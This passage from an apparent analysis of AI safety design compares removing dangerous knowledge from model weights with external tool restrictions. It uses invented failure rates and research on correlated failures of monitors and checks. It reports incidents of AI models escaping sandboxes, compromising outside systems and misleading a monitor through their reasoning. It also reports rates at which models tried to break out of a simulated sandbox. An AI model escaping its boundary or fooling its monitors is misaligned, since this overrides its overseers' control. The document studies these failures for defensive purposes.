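A calculation with invented failure rates shows what each approach adds. Suppose that removing hazardous biology from the weights fails in 10% of attempts to cause harm, that the tool boundary fails in 5%, and that every attempt succeeds if no barrier stops it. The laboratory wants to prevent three harms: dangerous advice, a misdirected order, and a project in which someone needs the agent both to plan dangerous work and to obtain the materials.

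| Design | Dangerous advice | Misdirected order | Project needing both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither restriction | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Weights only | 10% | 100% | 10% |
| External only | 100% | 5% | 5% |
| Both | 10% | 5% | 0.5% if failures are independent, up to 5% if they coincide |

Only the barrier in the weights restricts advice, so adding a perfect tool boundary would leave the figure for advice at 10%. The tool boundary is the only protection against a misdirected order, so the laboratory needs both restrictions to protect against both harms.

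Only the project has to get past two barriers. The chance that both fail is

P(both fail) = P(boundary fails) × P(removal fails, given that the boundary has failed)

If the failures are independent, removal still fails in 10% of the cases where the tool boundary fails, so both fail in 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005, or 0.5%, of attempts. If removal fails every time the boundary does, both fail in 5% of attempts. Out of 1,000 attempts, about 5 would succeed in the first case and about 50 in the second. In the second case, removing the knowledge adds no protection against the project beyond what the tool boundary already gives, though it still reduces dangerous advice.

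The risk from repeated attempts depends on whether failures are random. If each attempt has a random 0.5% chance of getting through, someone who tries 50 times has a 22% chance of succeeding at least once. At 5%, the chance is 92%. But many failures aren't random. A missing rule in the policy lets the same order through every time, and someone who has found one prompt that brings back a removed ability can probably use it again. For such failures, 10% and 5% are better read as the chances that a laboratory's system contains a lasting gap. Most laboratories would then be safe from repeated attempts, but the few with a gap would be vulnerable to all of them.

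### Why both barriers may fail together

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, give a more extreme version of the same calculation. Ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time would all fail together once in ten billion times if their failures were independent, but 10% of the time if their failures were perfectly correlated. They conclude that a less reliable technique can be worth more than a more reliable one if it fails in different circumstances. They studied ways of training and designing safe models, not tool boundaries, but the same arithmetic applies.

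*Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) describes the nuclear industry's rule that layers of protection must be independent, so that one common cause can't defeat several at once. It adds that the chance of failure is harder to assess for AI safeguards than for reactors. Giving the work to separate teams doesn't guarantee independence either, because people with similar training make similar mistakes in the same difficult places. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which separately written programs for the same task failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict.

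Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how often checks on agents' actions fail together, using 560 actions that the checks should have blocked. One set of fixed rules missed 13.4% of them, and a language model acting as a judge missed 10.5%. 1.3% got past both, close to the 1.4% expected if the two failed independently. With two language-model judges that each missed 10.5%, 5.2% got past both, compared with the 1.1% expected under independence.

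Checks that work in different ways therefore seem to complement each other better than two checks of the same kind. This is mildly encouraging for the laboratory, since a removed ability and an address check have little in common. But Yang didn't test removed abilities, and nobody in the experiment adapted an attack to the checks. The rules also missed more than half of a set of actions from another source, and combining them with a judge gave only about half the benefit it would have given if the two were independent.

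One of Anthropic's incidents shows that a monitor can repeat the mistake of the model it checks. Anthropic ran one of its monitoring systems on the Mythos 5 transcript to see whether it would have raised an alarm. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because it also read the model's reasoning, which repeatedly and mistakenly described the surroundings as simulated. When Anthropic left the reasoning out, the monitor flagged about 50%.

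Ability removal and tool restrictions don't process the same text, but they could share other causes of failure, such as an increase in the model's general ability. A stronger model might work out removed knowledge from related facts and find flaws in the software around it. Dung and Mai list extreme or sudden growth in ability among the conditions that could defeat several safety techniques at once.

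There is much stronger evidence that models can find security flaws than that they can work out knowledge removed from them. Opus 5 improved greatly at attacking software although Anthropic had avoided training it on such tasks, and OpenAI's models found a way out of a sealed environment. GPT-2's unexpected French, which Rathi and Radford discuss, came from stray phrases in its training data, so it doesn't show that a model can work out missing knowledge. In the GRAM experiments by Roland and colleagues, larger models did not close the gap that filtering had left, but the experiments didn't measure what a model could work out by reasoning at length. A much stronger model might still be able to reconstruct a missing subject.

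A more immediate problem is that a boundary failure can undo the removal. If the laboratory's agent unexpectedly gained internet access, it could look up the missing virology or ask a model that still had that knowledge. The first failure would then cause the second, even if the model was no stronger than expected. If access restored the ability in half of these cases (another invented figure), the chance of completing the project would be 0.05 × 0.50 = 2.5%, five times the estimate that treats the two failures as independent.

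The people who design the restrictions can also cause both to fail. If nobody at the laboratory or the developer has recognised that a harmless-looking technique is dangerous, neither the list of subjects to remove nor the list of purchases to block will include it. Having different people write the two lists would help, but Knight and Leveson's result suggests this would not be enough.

### Could removing cyber ability protect the boundary?

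To address the worry about stronger models, the developer could remove the ability to attack software as well as the hazardous biology. A model that can't find or use software flaws is less likely to get through the enforcement layer, so removing this ability from the weights would make the external restriction more reliable. The laboratory's ordering agent would lose little, since it doesn't need to break into anything.

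How much removing cyber ability helps depends on why boundaries fail. Suppose that, of the invented 5% failure rate, 3 percentage points come from wrong policies and open connections, and 2 come from flaws that take skill to exploit. Removing cyber ability completely would then lower the rate to 3% at best. If the biology removal failed independently of the boundary, the chance of completing the project would fall from 0.5% to 0.3%.

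The 2026 incidents include both types of failure. OpenAI's models had to exploit an unknown flaw to get out, so weaker cyber abilities might have kept them in. The Claude models used an open path and then, according to Anthropic, compromised the outside systems with basic techniques. One of them was Opus 4.7. During its training, Anthropic had tried to reduce its cyber abilities more than its other abilities. The incident shows that developers who attempt a partial reduction still need to check that the boundary is closed, but it doesn't show that thorough removal would fail, because the size of the reduction is unknown.

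Thorough removal of cyber ability is also unproven. GRAM's cybersecurity module came closest, but Roland and colleagues measured how well their model predicted cybersecurity papers and did not test whether it could escape from a sandbox. Removal would be harder in a coding agent because, as Opus 5's results suggest, ordinary debugging skills also help a model find security flaws.

Ability also isn't the only thing that determines whether a model tests its boundary. Anthropic gave eight models coding tasks that they couldn't complete without probing or breaking out of a simulated sandbox, and recorded how often each one tried:

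| Model | Runs with an attempt to cross the boundary |
|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 70% |
| Mythos 5 | 59% |
| Opus 4.6 | 56% |
| Opus 4.7 | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 35% |
| Sonnet 5 | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0% |

Mythos 5.1 was the most capable of these models and never tried to cross a boundary. Anthropic suspects the differences between models come mainly from how much each had learned to cheat during training, but it hasn't confirmed this. It also warns that simulation results may not carry over to real systems. Even so, a developer can evidently make a model less inclined to cross boundaries without making it less capable, which may be more practical than removing cyber ability from an agent that must write software.

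None of these results directly tests whether removing cyber ability makes a boundary safer. A direct test would put two models that differ only in that ability in the same sandbox, with the same undiscovered flaws. Researchers would also need to leave a connection open in some runs, to measure how much of the benefit disappears when the model doesn't have to break through anything.
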